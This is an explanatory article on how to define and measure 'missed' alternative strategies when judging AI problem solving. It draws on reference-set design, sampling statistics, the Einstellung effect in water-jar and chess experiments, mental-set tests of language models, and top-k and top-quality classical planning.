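# Defining a missed alternative strategy when judging AI problem solving

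## What it means to miss a strategy

A missed strategy is a way of solving a task that is on a list of known solutions but that a solver did not produce under stated conditions. The idea matters in evaluating AI systems because most tests record only whether an answer is right, and many tasks can be solved in several ways. For example, a timetable can meet all its constraints in more than one way, and a geometry problem may be solvable with either coordinates or similar triangles. A count of correct answers does not show which solution a system found or whether it overlooked a better one.

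Someone who says an agent "missed a better way" is comparing what the agent did with a written or remembered list of available strategies. The same behavior can be judged differently against a different list, so the list, or reference set, needs as much scrutiny as the agent.

### Where the list comes from

A *complete reference* is a list proved to contain every valid solution. Such a list is possible when the task has a formal statement and is small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, used puzzles in which five entities each take a different one of five values. A list of exclusions ("E1 is not in V2") leaves exactly two, four or six valid assignments. Since there are only 120 possible assignments, a program can check them all. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution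 Problems*, did the same with 270 small puzzles, including mazes and Sudoku grids, each with three to eight correct answers. A judge with such a list can be sure that a missing solution existed, but can still be wrong about why the AI didn't give it.

Most tasks are too large or too loosely stated for that. The usual substitute is a *human-found pool*, the set of solutions that a group of people produced. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to 80 American mathematics competition problems, written by members of the online community Art of Problem Solving, and sorted them into 217 families. Pools can be much larger in programming, where the benchmark *DivAlgo* (2026) covers 9,193 problems with a mean of 176.4 correct human submissions each. Psychologists who measure creativity use the same principle when they score an answer's originality by how unusual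 it is in a reference group, as *Mathematical Creativity in Adults* describes. A pool of any size contains only what those people found. The four language models tested in *Beyond Accuracy* produced 50 valid strategies outside the 217 families, and the paper itself calls its pool incomplete.

In a *post hoc judgement*, an expert or another model reads the output and then decides what the solver should have found, without a list made in advance. For some tasks, there is little else to go on. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) discusses tasks such as drawing a diagram from a verbal description, which have no finite set of reference answers. These judgements can be inconsistent. On one benchmark reviewed in the paper, scores for identical outputs varied by up to 2% when the same model judged them again with a different random seed. Human experts are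 also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge something as more foreseeable once one knows it.

### Definitions and notation

A *valid solution* is an output that meets every stated requirement of the task, whether or not anyone anticipated it. Two valid solutions may differ only in wording or in the names of variables, so an evaluator also needs a *sameness rule*, which decides when two solutions count as the same strategy. A *strategy* is then a class of valid solutions that the rule treats as one. After grouping everything by that rule, write

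- *S* for the set of all strategies that exist for the task,
- *R* for the strategies in the reference set,
- *A* for the strategies that appear among the solver's valid outputs.

The missed strategies are *R* ∖ *A*, the members of *R* that are not in *A*. The reference is complete when *R* = *S*.

A single function can check both whether a solution is valid and whether two solutions use the same strategy. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ModeBench, around a verifier *V*(*y*, *s*) that takes an output *y* and the task's specification *s*. It returns either failure or the label of a "solution mode", their term for a strategy. Two accepted outputs belong to the same mode exactly when their labels match. The verifier can recognise a valid solution that nobody has catalogued, and d'Aliberti and colleagues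 warn that their catalogues may not include every solution it accepts.

### One agent, two verdicts

Suppose that six strategies exist for a task, *a* to *f*. A human-found pool contains *a* to *d*. An agent produces *a* and *e*.

| Strategy | In the pool? | Produced? | Against the full set | Against the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | yes | found | found |
| *b*, *c*, *d* | yes | no | missed | missed |
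| *e* | no | yes | found | no entry to match |
| *f* | no | no | missed | invisible |

The agent missed four strategies from the full set, since *S* ∖ *A* = {*b*, *c*, *d*, *f*}. It missed three from the pool, which lacks *f* because neither the people nor the agent thought of it. As long as every strategy in the pool is valid, omitting strategies from the pool can only lower the number counted as missed.

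A thin pool can raise the agent's miss rate. The agent missed four of the six strategies in the full set (67%) but three of the four in the pool (75%), which omits *e*, a strategy the agent found. A grader who uses the pool as an answer key would also mark *e* wrong and report that half of the agent's answers failed, when both were valid. The grader can avoid this error by checking *e* against the task's requirements instead of the pool. All these counts assume that *a* to *f* are six distinct strategies. That depends on the rule for deciding when two strategies are the same, and evaluators disagree about such rules.

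### Four senses of "missed"

Let *b* be the strategy the evaluator cares about. In the plainest sense, the agent missed *b* if *b* never appeared in its outputs. *R* ∖ *A* expresses only this fact about the record.

An agent may also produce *b* and then submit *a*. This tends to happen in systems that sample many answers to a question and return the most common one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes hard problems on which the correct answer appears among the attempts but loses the vote to a more common wrong one. The paper calls the difference between what a system can generate and what it can identify as correct the "identifiability gap". Whether *b* counts as missed depends on whether *A* contains every attempt or only the final answer, so the evaluator has to state which.

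A much stronger claim is that the solver *cannot* produce *b*. Absence is poor evidence for it, as an experiment on schoolchildren illustrates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Potential Flexibility Into Flexible Performance*, gave 121 Chinese eighth-graders twelve linear equations, each of which had a shortcut: 4(*x* − 2) = 24 goes faster if one divides by 4 before multiplying out the bracket. The students went through the test three times. They first solved the equations, then wrote down as many other methods as they could, and finally picked the best method for each. On average they opened with the shortcut on 6.31 equations, but on 8.79 they showed that they knew both methods and rated the shortcut best. The difference means that, for the average student, there were at least two and a half equations on which he or she could write down the better method, preferred it on reflection,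 and had begun with something else. (Some may have invented the shortcut only when the second pass asked for alternatives, so the figure is not a pure measure of what they knew at the start.)

Hou and Tang ask language models a similar question, adding clues until only the neglected solution fits. A solution is *recoverable* if the model rarely gives it unprompted but does give it when the clues are added. Success shows that the model can reach the solution with the extra information, but doesn't show that the model considered that solution the first time.

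Finally, *b* may not have been worth finding. The prompt in those puzzles accepts any solution that satisfies the facts, so a model that returns one of six loses nothing on that request by omitting the other five, though the omission would matter to a user who wants several schedules to choose from. Looking for alternatives also takes effort. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people took longer to answer when they switched between methods, so it can be sensible to stick with a method that works. Because the set *R* ∖ *A* is unranked, anyone who calls *b* a missed *better* way has to name the measure on which *b* beats *a*, and should also say how much effort it would have taken to find *b*.

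### Why the number of attempts matters

A solver that gives one answer to one request can show at most one strategy, so it misses all the others even if it could use them. Repeated requests make such misses less likely. If a solver uses a strategy with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the strategy is absent from all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 5%, this probability is 95% after one attempt and 0.95^32, or about 19%, after 32 attempts.

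The expected number of distinct strategies a solver shows in *K* attempts is the sum, over all strategies, of the chance that each appears at least once. d'Aliberti and colleagues write this as the sum over *c* of 1 − (1 − *P* *q*_*c*)^*K*, where *P* is the chance that an attempt is correct and *q*_*c* is the share of correct answers that use strategy *c*. A solver that is always correct, and uses *a* 75% of the time and each of *b* to *f* 5% of the time, misses five of the six strategies in one attempt but only about one on average in 32 attempts. The number of strategies missed therefore means little unless a report also gives the number of attempts.

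On a subset of 20 competition problems with 55 pool strategies, Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered 28 strategies in one run, 36 after a second and 38 after a third. The number of missed strategies thus fell from 27 to 17 with no change to the model.

Many attempts without a strategy also do not prove that the AI is unable to use it. If *b* appears in none of 32 independent attempts, an evaluator can rule out only rates above roughly 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

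The calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. The 5% must be the rate on the problem at hand, because an average over many problems can give a different result. Suppose a solver uses the strategy 10% of the time on half of the problems and never on the rest. The average is still 5%, but the strategy is now absent from 32 attempts on about 52% of the problems, not 19%. Bay and Yearick prove that when attempts with an average success rate *s* are correlated, 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* is only an upper bound on the chance of at least one success. The actual chance can be well below this bound. In *CurveShift* (2026), a study of progress in AI agents, older models solved hard items on 3.8% of single attempts. A simulation with independent attempts implied that they would solve 19.6% of these items within ten tries, but the measured figure was 7.0%.

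Some strategies don't appear even after more attempts than most evaluators could run. d'Aliberti and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol answer each problem in a set 512 times. Their Python tasks have several hundred distinct solutions on average, but the 512 attempts produced between one and four.

The reference also comes from multiple attempts. A pool of 176 programs is typically the work of many programmers, and it would be unreasonable to expect one programmer, or one run of a model, to match it. When an evaluator compares a single output with such a pool, part of the gap is due only to the difference in the number of attempts.

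### What the absence does not explain

Most missed strategies have three competing explanations. *Satisficing* is stopping at the first option that is good enough. *Limited search* is failing to reach an option for lack of time, samples, memory or knowledge. *Proxy fixation* is continuing to pursue a stand-in for the goal when another available option would serve the goal better.

Suppose an agent is asked to find a cheap delivery route. It returns *a*, the shortest road, but *b* is longer, avoids the tolls and costs less. The agent may have stopped because *a* was under budget, or it may have run out of time before it got to *b*. It may also have been minimising distance all along, and would have kept doing so even if shown *b*. The record is the same in all three cases, with *a* in *A* and *b* not. Zhou and Shbita make a similar complaint about benchmark scores for ill-defined tasks, where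 a low score often leaves the cause of the failure unclear.

Proxy fixation is the hardest of the three diagnoses to establish, because it requires showing that *b* served the goal better, that *b* was available to this solver, and that the solver was guided by a proxy rather than the goal itself. The fact that *b* is in *R* ∖ *A* establishes none of these. Separating the explanations requires experiments that change the task, such as those with the video game CoinRun.

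Models can miss strategies even when proxy fixation is impossible by definition. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, every valid assignment meets the stated goal equally well, so no neglected assignment could have served it better. The models still concentrated on one solution. On problems with six solutions, the most frequent one made up 58–72% of the valid answers, compared with about 26% if the models had chosen uniformly.

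## Water jars and chess: people who miss a shorter solution

People who have solved several problems in one way tend to keep using that way even when a shorter one is available. Psychologists call this the mental-set effect, or the *Einstellung* effect, after a German word for an attitude or setting. In the experiments that demonstrate it, the experimenter builds the shorter solution into the problem and so knows it exists. Control groups show whether the people who missed the shorter solution could have found it in other circumstances.

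### Luchins's water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiment in 1942. He asked people to imagine three jars, *A*, *B* and *C*, and to measure out a given amount of water with them. A solver may fill a jar to the brim, empty it, or pour it into another jar until the first is empty or the second is full. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solver fills *B*, then pours from it to fill *A* once and *C* twice, leaving 100 units in *B*.

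Luchins began with five or six problems of this kind (accounts differ on the number), which trained people to use the formula *B* − *A* − 2*C*. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that people then got two *critical* problems, which they could solve with the trained formula or a shorter one. Next came an *extinction* problem, which looked the same but which the trained formula didn't solve, and then two more critical problems.

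| Problem | Jars *A*, *B*, *C* | Target | Trained formula, *B* − *A* − 2*C* | Shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | none |
| Critical | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 6 = 20 | *A* − *C* = 23 − 3 = 20 |
| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 6 = 42 (wrong) | *A* − *C* = 28 − 3 = 25 |

Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages. In one group of college freshmen, according to Shulman, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of participants failed to notice the shorter method on the critical problems, and 64% then failed the extinction problem. In a control group that skipped the training and started with the critical problems, only 5% failed the extinction problem. According to Futility Closet's *The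 Einstellung Effect* (2022), untrained people find the short solution to a critical problem at once.

Both groups faced the same extinction problem, so its difficulty can't explain the gap between 64% and 5%. If the two failure rates among trained people describe the same participants, at least 16% missed the short method while the long one worked but found it once the long one failed, so they were able to find it all along. The experiment supports a stronger conclusion about the 64%, because they failed even when the short method was the only way to the answer.

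According to Futility Closet, more than half of Luchins's trained subjects found the short solution when he told them "Don't be blind". The warning contained nothing about jars, so it can't have supplied the method. A sizeable minority still missed the short solution, however, and in a 1950 article Luchins and his wife Edith judged most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect "quite ineffective". Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for running experiments, reproduces the article's opening.

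### Listing the pourings

"Missed" has a definite meaning in these problems because anyone can list the possible pourings. In the critical problem, jars *A*, *B* and *C* start empty and hold 23, 49 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure 20. The solver must start by filling a jar, and no single jar holds 20 units. The solver can then change the jars' contents in five ways, by filling either of the other two jars, emptying the full one, or pouring from it into either of the others. Of the 15 possible two-move sequences, only filling *A* and then filling *C* from it leaves 20 units in a jar. The trained method takes five moves, in which the solver fills *B*, fills *A* from it, fills *C* from it, empties *C*, and fills *C* from *B* again.

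A solution can be lengthened indefinitely by filling a jar and emptying it again, so a finite list needs a limit on length and a rule for which solutions count as the same. A natural rule is to treat solutions with the same formula as one, whatever the order of the pourings. If length is the number of jarfuls added or removed, three formulas of at most four jarfuls give 20. Two are familiar, *A* − *C* and *B* − *A* − 2*C*. The third is 3*A* − *B*, or 69 − 49 = 20. The solver fills the 23-unit jar three times and pours it into the 49-unit jar each time, which leaves 20 units in the smaller jar after the third pouring.

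Psychologists usually call the critical problem a "two-solution" problem, but a third formula also solves it. This formula doesn't affect whether people miss the shortest solution, which is what Luchins wanted to know.

### A familiar checkmate and a shorter one

Solving half a dozen puzzles doesn't make anyone an expert, so the water jar experiments don't show whether real expertise makes people less likely to miss a shorter solution or more likely. Chess is a good way to test this because players have numerical ratings and know certain sequences by heart. In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found that 10 of 12 players overlooked shorter checkmates when a well-known one was available. However, he had asked them to find mate as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to take the first one they saw.

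Bilalić and colleagues removed the time limit and asked players for the shortest way to win. Their board allowed a *smothered mate*, a five-move sequence that all good players know. In it, White sacrifices the queen to make an enemy piece block the king's last escape square, then mates with a knight. The board also allowed a less familiar mate in three moves. On a second, control board, one black bishop was moved to a different square, where it guarded the square the knight needed. The smothered mate no longer worked, but the three-move mate still did.

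The strongest players saw the first board, and those who missed the shorter mate then saw the control board. Weaker players saw only the control board.

| Players | Number | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate, both mates possible | Found the short mate, control board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 6 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
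| Masters | 11 | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | 0 | – | 0% |

Every Candidate Master missed the three-move mate on the first board and found it on the second, the control, so they all had the knowledge it required. Comparing them with weaker players shows how much the familiar mate got in the way. When the familiar mate was available, Candidate Masters were no better at finding the three-move mate than average club players were without it, and each of the next two ranks also matched players about three standard deviations below them. These groups are small (18% of the Masters is two people), but the same gap appeared in a second experiment with other positions.

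The players who failed had a second try at nearly the same position, but the earlier exposure slowed them down instead of helping as practice. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) compared them with players of similar strength who saw only the control board. The newcomers found the mate in 37 seconds on average, while those who had already struggled with the first board took 78.

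Lack of effort is harder to rule out. All the players spotted the smothered mate first and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who found the shorter mate did so after a median of 7 to 10 seconds, depending on rank. The others gave up after 8 or 9 seconds, so the better players hadn't just looked for longer. But on the control board the Masters needed 44 seconds on average and the Candidate Masters 120, so some of the people who gave up after 8 seconds might well have succeeded with another minute.

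The second experiment used new players, five pairs of positions and the more ordinary instruction to find the best move within five minutes. One pair was so easy that all the experts solved it. On the other four, International Masters and Grand Masters together found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Everyone who missed a best move found it on the matching control board, so the original result probably did not depend on a quirk of one position.

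Players sometimes thought of the best move first, even though it was supposed to be unfamiliar, and in those cases they had no familiar idea to overcome. Bilalić and colleagues therefore looked at the other cases separately. On the three positions where anyone had seen the best move at once, the top group later found it in 11 of the 12 remaining cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. So greater skill helped even after a player had started with the weaker idea.

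In a third experiment, twelve specialists in one opening faced a position in which a standard plan worked despite a feature that normally ruins it. Four of the five Grand Masters chose the plan, and the other eight players did not. This miss differed from the earlier ones because most players had mentioned the plan while thinking aloud but judged it bad.

### Where the players looked

Verbal reports could not show why players who were trying to find the three-move mate failed to see it, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of a new group of players. They compared the time spent looking at squares relevant only to the smothered mate with the time spent on squares relevant only to the shorter one. The players whose board allowed both mates were Candidate Masters, and none of them found the shorter mate. While they believed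 they were looking for an alternative, their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate. Players with the control board at first divided their attention about equally between the two sets of squares, then concentrated on the squares that mattered shortly before they announced the answer.

According to Bilalić and McLeod, the five players whose board had both mates took 37 seconds on average to declare the smothered mate the fastest. The newcomers to the control board found the short mate in the same average time, but the first group spent part of its time finding and checking the smothered mate. When the experimenters told the five players that the short mate had been there, one insisted that it must have been a different problem.

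Five players and one position are a small sample, and where players look doesn't always show what they are thinking. A player who keeps thinking about the smothered mate will also keep looking at its squares, so the recordings alone don't prove that looking in the wrong place caused the failure. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the measurement with 17 experts and 17 less experienced club players. In one of their positions, the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the part of the board relevant to that move until the end, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it.

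In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, and most of the weaker players didn't either. The familiar move seems to have held their attention mainly when it was good enough to play. This comparison is less reliable than the one between a board and its control, because the good move and the blunders came from different positions.

### When repeating a method is reasonable

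If a method works, looking for a better one may take more time than it saves. Shulman made this objection to the water jar problems in 1951, arguing that a person who knows the long formula can finish a critical problem in a few seconds and would probably take longer to discover the short one.

A small calculation shows how this works. Let *L* be the time the long method takes, *S* the time the short one takes, *k* the time needed to look for a shortcut, *p* the chance that there is one to find, and *n* the number of remaining problems on which it would help. Looking pays only if

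*p* × *n* × (*L* − *S*) > *k*.

Suppose that *L* is 8 seconds, *S* is 3 and *k* is 4. Someone who has met no shortcut in five problems might put *p* at 1/7. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives the same value. On a single problem, looking for a shortcut then saves 5/7 of a second on average but takes 4 seconds. Even if the shortcut, once found, worked on all five problems that follow the training, the expected saving would be about 3.6 seconds, still less than the time spent looking. With these invented but plausible numbers, a person who keeps using the long method is managing time sensibly.

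The objection accounts well for what people do on critical problems. *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies* describes an experiment with six jug problems in which some subjects were told that one elaborate formula would solve them all. Those subjects worked quickly, missed the simpler solutions to the last three problems, and explained that they had kept to the formula for "speed and convenience". Crooks and McNeil, in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more training made later performance worse. A sensible solver would also look for shortcuts less often with more training, since each problem without one lowers *p*, but a theory based on habit makes the same prediction.

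Programmers show a similar pattern. Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, surveyed 129 Python developers and found that 57 used a clumsy construction even though they had ticked the recommended one on a list of functions they knew. An example is adding up numbers with a loop instead of Python's built-in `sum`. In the main experiment, which 39 developers completed, neither changing the code editor's colours nor adding an instruction to forget the earlier solutions got them to switch. The clumsy code ran correctly, and neither intervention gave developers a new reason to change it.

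In the extinction problem, by contrast, the trained formula leaves 42 units when the target is 25, so sticking with it saves no effort. Giving up takes little effort, but the control group could also give up, and almost all of its members solved the problem. Perhaps the training had convinced people that the formula always worked, so they took its failure as proof that the problem had no solution. If so, they failed because of a false belief, and the effort of searching mattered little.

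A 1950 experiment by Robert Harris, which Shulman summarises, also suggests that the critical and extinction problems measure different things. Harris put some subjects under stress, for example by criticising them or giving them an unsolvable task. These subjects took longer than the others to solve the extinction problem but used the long method no more often on the critical one.

The behavior of Shulman's own rats is also hard to explain by the effort of searching. Ten hungry rats learned to run straight to food and made ten runs by the short path. Shulman then used a harness to force each rat along a zigzag path about fifty times. After he took the harness off, they ran the zigzag path far more than they had before, although the short path was open and they had already used it.

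The chess players fall in between. The experimenters had asked for the shortest mate, so a player who settled for five moves had not done what was asked. Stopping after 8 seconds may still have been reasonable given what players believe about themselves. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to twelve other experts and asked them how many players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters and 74% of Masters would find it, but only 0% and 18% did. A player who expects to see a three-move mate almost at once has little reason to keep looking after a few seconds without finding one.

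The time and effort of searching cannot explain the eye movements, because a player who has decided to look for an alternative gains nothing by looking at the squares of the mate already found.

### Mental-set tests of language models

Researchers have also tested language models for mental sets, with less conclusive results. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tests Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, all released in 2024, on problems about mathematical equivalence. Worked examples in the prompt improved the models' performance but did not change the number of steps they took to reach the answer. The models took more steps when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper concludes that the models show mental sets, because people can solve the simpler problems in one step while the models needed several to be accurate.

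That conclusion is hard to accept on this evidence. Luchins inferred a mental set from a difference between trained and untrained people. The worked examples are the closest equivalent here to his training, and they did not change the length of the solutions. The extra steps appeared when the prompt asked the models to write out their reasoning, which one would expect to make an answer longer.

An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort sixteen clues into four groups of four. Some clues seem to belong together but don't, and the study likens the way they mislead solvers to the Einstellung effect. Since each puzzle has a single correct arrangement, a model that follows a false link gets it wrong. The test is therefore more like Luchins's extinction problem than his critical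 ones, where a person who misses the short method still gives a correct answer.

A closer copy of Luchins's experiment would be easy to run on a model. An evaluator would put five solved *B* − *A* − 2*C* problems in the prompt, followed by a critical problem, and repeat this in many fresh conversations. The control would be the same critical problem without the examples. The difference in how often the model used the long formula would measure the effect of the examples. The jar sizes should be new, because Luchins's are in print and a model may have memorised the answers.

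Each run could then end with an extinction problem. Like the chess control board or Hou and Tang's added clues, this would separate models that can't find the short method from models that can but don't use it. If a model used the long formula on jars like 23, 49 and 3 and then solved a problem like 28, 76 and 3, it would have shown that it could find the short method, and its earlier use of the long formula would have added three unnecessary moves.

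## Classical planning: listing every plan

Anyone can list the pourings in a jar problem by hand, but few tasks are that small. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI, have written programs that list solutions to larger tasks. Given a formal description of a task, some of these programs return every solution up to a chosen cost and prove that none is missing. Planning is therefore the best source of complete references, although the lists need a lot of work before anyone can use them to judge an agent.

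### A planning task

A *classical planning task* consists of a set of possible states, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a *precondition* (when the action is possible), an *effect* (what it changes) and a cost. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that begins in the starting state, meets each action's precondition and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is *optimal* if no other plan has a lower cost.

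Suppose that a van and two parcels are at a depot, and both parcels have to get to a shop.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load a parcel at a place | van and parcel are at that place | parcel is in the van |
| Unload a parcel at a place | van is at that place, parcel is in the van | parcel is at that place |
| Drive from one place to the other | van is at the first place | van is at the second place |

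With two parcels and two places, there are ten actions. The van can be in two places and each parcel in three, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 states. Each action has a cost of 1. The lowest-cost plans load both parcels, drive to the shop and unload both, for a total cost of 5. The goal specifies only the parcels' locations, so the van may finish anywhere.

*Top-k planning* asks for the *k* lowest-cost plans. No plan outside the list may have a lower cost than a plan on it, and if fewer than *k* plans exist, the list must contain them all. In *Top-Quality Planning*, Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea (2020) argue that *k* is often arbitrary. They propose *top-quality planning*, which asks for every plan whose cost is at most some bound *q*.

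The van has four plans of cost 5, because there are two orders for loading the parcels and two for unloading them. Another four, of cost 6, add a drive back to the depot. There are 54 plans of cost 7. In two of them, the van makes two trips, carrying one parcel each time. The rest contain wasted moves, such as unloading a parcel at the depot and loading it again. Top-quality planning with a bound of 7 therefore returns 62 plans. Since a top-k planner can return plans of equal cost in any order, an evaluator would have to ask for 61 plans to be sure of seeing one with two trips.

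### Find a plan, forbid it, search again

One family of planners builds the list with an ordinary program that finds a single optimal plan. Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning*, describe the loop:

1. The program finds an optimal plan.
2. A second program rewrites the task so that it keeps every plan except that one.
3. The first program solves the rewritten task, and the loop continues until there are *k* plans or no plan remains.

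The rewriting adds a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 and changes to 0 as soon as the solver's actions differ from the forbidden plan. Further variables record how much of that plan the solver has followed. The new goal requires the flag to be 0. If the forbidden plan is "load 1, load 2, drive, unload 1, unload 2", a solver that repeats it gets both parcels to the shop with the flag still at 1, so it has not reached the new goal. A solver that loads parcel 2 first sets the flag to 0 and can then continue as usual.

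The list can't omit a plan with a lower cost than one it contains, because the omitted plan would have remained valid after every rewriting and the optimal planner would have returned it first. In *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning*, Katz, Lee and Sohrabi (2024) use the same idea to check a finished list from any source. They forbid every plan on the list and then prove that the remaining task has no plan of cost *q* or less.

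Each round needs a new search, so a large *k* takes a lot of computation. The 2018 planner avoids some rounds by deriving extra plans from those it has already found. For example, suppose a robot must carry four balls to another room, two at a time. The planner gets 16 plans from one by swapping the order of neighbouring pick-ups and neighbouring drops.

Symbolic search instead handles whole sets of states at once and stores each set in a compact diagram. In the van example, it begins with only the starting state. After one action, it has a set of three states: parcel 1 is in the van, parcel 2 is in the van, or the empty van is at the shop. It continues until a set contains a goal state, then works backwards to reconstruct every path to that state.

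An ordinary search for one optimal plan discards states it has already expanded. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) describes a search that keeps them, because a second visit to a state may belong to a longer plan. In one example, a robot must carry a ball from one room to another. The shortest plan takes three actions, and the next two take five each because the robot needlessly drops the ball and picks it up again. On tasks from planning competitions, a symbolic search from both ends did as well as the find-and-forbid method for *k* = 1 and better from *k* = 2 onwards.

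### Why 62 plans are not 62 strategies

Six actions that don't affect one another can be ordered in 6! = 720 ways, and each order appears as a separate plan in a list of plans. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea give an example with two cities, three trucks, an aeroplane and four packages. It has 6,602,112 optimal plans, each with 20 actions. Half are reorderings of one plan, and the other half are reorderings of a second plan that differs only in which of two interchangeable trucks collects the packages in one of the cities. A dispatcher might well consider them all the same strategy.

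As in the jar problems, pointless loops make the list infinite unless there is a limit such as a cost bound. If driving had zero cost, the list would be infinite even with a cost bound.

Planning researchers have several ways to shorten the list, and each amounts to a different sameness rule or a rule for leaving plans out.

*Loopless* planning excludes any plan that visits the same state twice. As there are finitely many states, the list is always finite.

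*Unordered* top-quality planning treats two plans as equivalent if they use the same actions the same number of times, in any order. The planner can forbid a plan and all its reorderings in one step by counting how often each action occurs. With this method, Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea found all the optimal plans for 41% more tasks than a top-k planner did.

*Subset* top-quality planning allows a list to omit a plan if every action in some listed plan also appears in the omitted one. According to Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, the smallest such list is always finite, while an unordered list can still be infinite. Each repetition of a free action changes the plan's action counts, so the result is a new plan under the unordered rule.

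*Quotient* top-quality planning leaves the choice of rule to the user. The user supplies an equivalence relation *N*, which divides the plans into classes. If *N*[*π*] is the class that contains plan *π*, the planner must find a set *P* such that

⋃_{*π* ∈ *P*} *N*[*π*] = {all plans of cost at most *q*}.

A solution must include at least one plan from every class. Unordered planning is the special case in which *N* relates plans that use the same actions the same number of times. If equivalent plans have the same cost, a solution always exists, because no class can contain plans on both sides of the bound.

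In the van example, someone who cares how the parcels travel could treat two plans as equivalent if they have the same cost and match on whether both parcels are unloaded for good during a single visit to the shop. The table compares the resulting lists and shows how an agent that submits one lowest-cost plan would do against each.

| List, up to cost 7 | Entries | Entries the agent missed | What happens to the two-trip plans |
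|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan | 62 | 61 | two separate entries |
| Loopless | 10 | 9 | two separate entries |
| Unordered | 7 | 6 | share an entry with 20 wasteful plans |
| Quotient, by cost and visits | 4 | 3 | share an entry with 4 wasteful plans |
| Subset | 1 | 0 | left out |

The agent gave the same answer each time, but it missed between 0 and 61 entries. No rule is right for every purpose. The unordered rule treats making two trips as the same plan as loading both parcels, driving to the shop, back to the depot and to the shop again, and then unloading, because both use the same actions. The subset rule excludes the two-trip plans because they contain every action of the one-trip plan plus two extra drives. That suits someone who wants to remove waste, but it also removes what most people would call the main alternative.

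Sometimes only part of the order matters. *Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lets the user name a set of actions whose order the planner must preserve. Two plans are then equivalent if they use each action the same number of times and the named actions come in the same order. Suppose the task is to pack a box, seal it and print a label. The box must be packed before it is sealed, but the label can be printed at any time, so there are three plans. If the order of sealing and printing matters, the two plans that print before sealing count as one, and the plan that prints after sealing stays separate.

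Such a list is useful partly because the formal task may lack a precondition. If the label has to go inside the box but nobody wrote that down, an unordered planner might return only the plan that seals the box first. In their experiments, the largest reduction Katz, Lee and colleagues achieved was from 4 million plans to 8. They chose the important actions by hand for each kind of task, so those 8 plans also depend on a human decision about which differences count.

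### Counting plans without listing them

Some questions about a set of plans can be answered without listing the plans. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents Planalyst, a program that translates a task into a logical formula. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one plan up to a given length. Planalyst then converts the formula into a form that makes its solutions quick to count.

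A user can work out how common an action is from the counts. Driving back to the depot, for example, occurs in 26 of the van's 62 plans, or 42%. A user can also find the *facets*, which are actions that some plans use and others don't. The van's five facets are driving back, unloading either parcel at the depot and loading either parcel at the shop. Its other five actions are essential and occur in all 62 plans.

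Facets are useful for checking a judge's claim that an agent should have used a certain action, because a query can show whether any plan within the length bound uses it. Users can also require one action and see how much choice remains, which lets them explore a set of plans too large to read.

Facet queries also have lower computational complexity than counting. The table gives results from Speck, Hecher and colleagues, and earlier results they cite, for plans whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the task.

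| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is there a plan? | NP-complete |
| Does some plan use this action? | NP-complete |
| Does every plan use this action? | coNP-complete |
| Is this action a facet? | NP-complete |
| Are there at least *k* plans? | PP-hard |
| How many plans are there? | #P-complete |
| Is the share of plans that meet a condition exactly *p*? | C₌P-complete |

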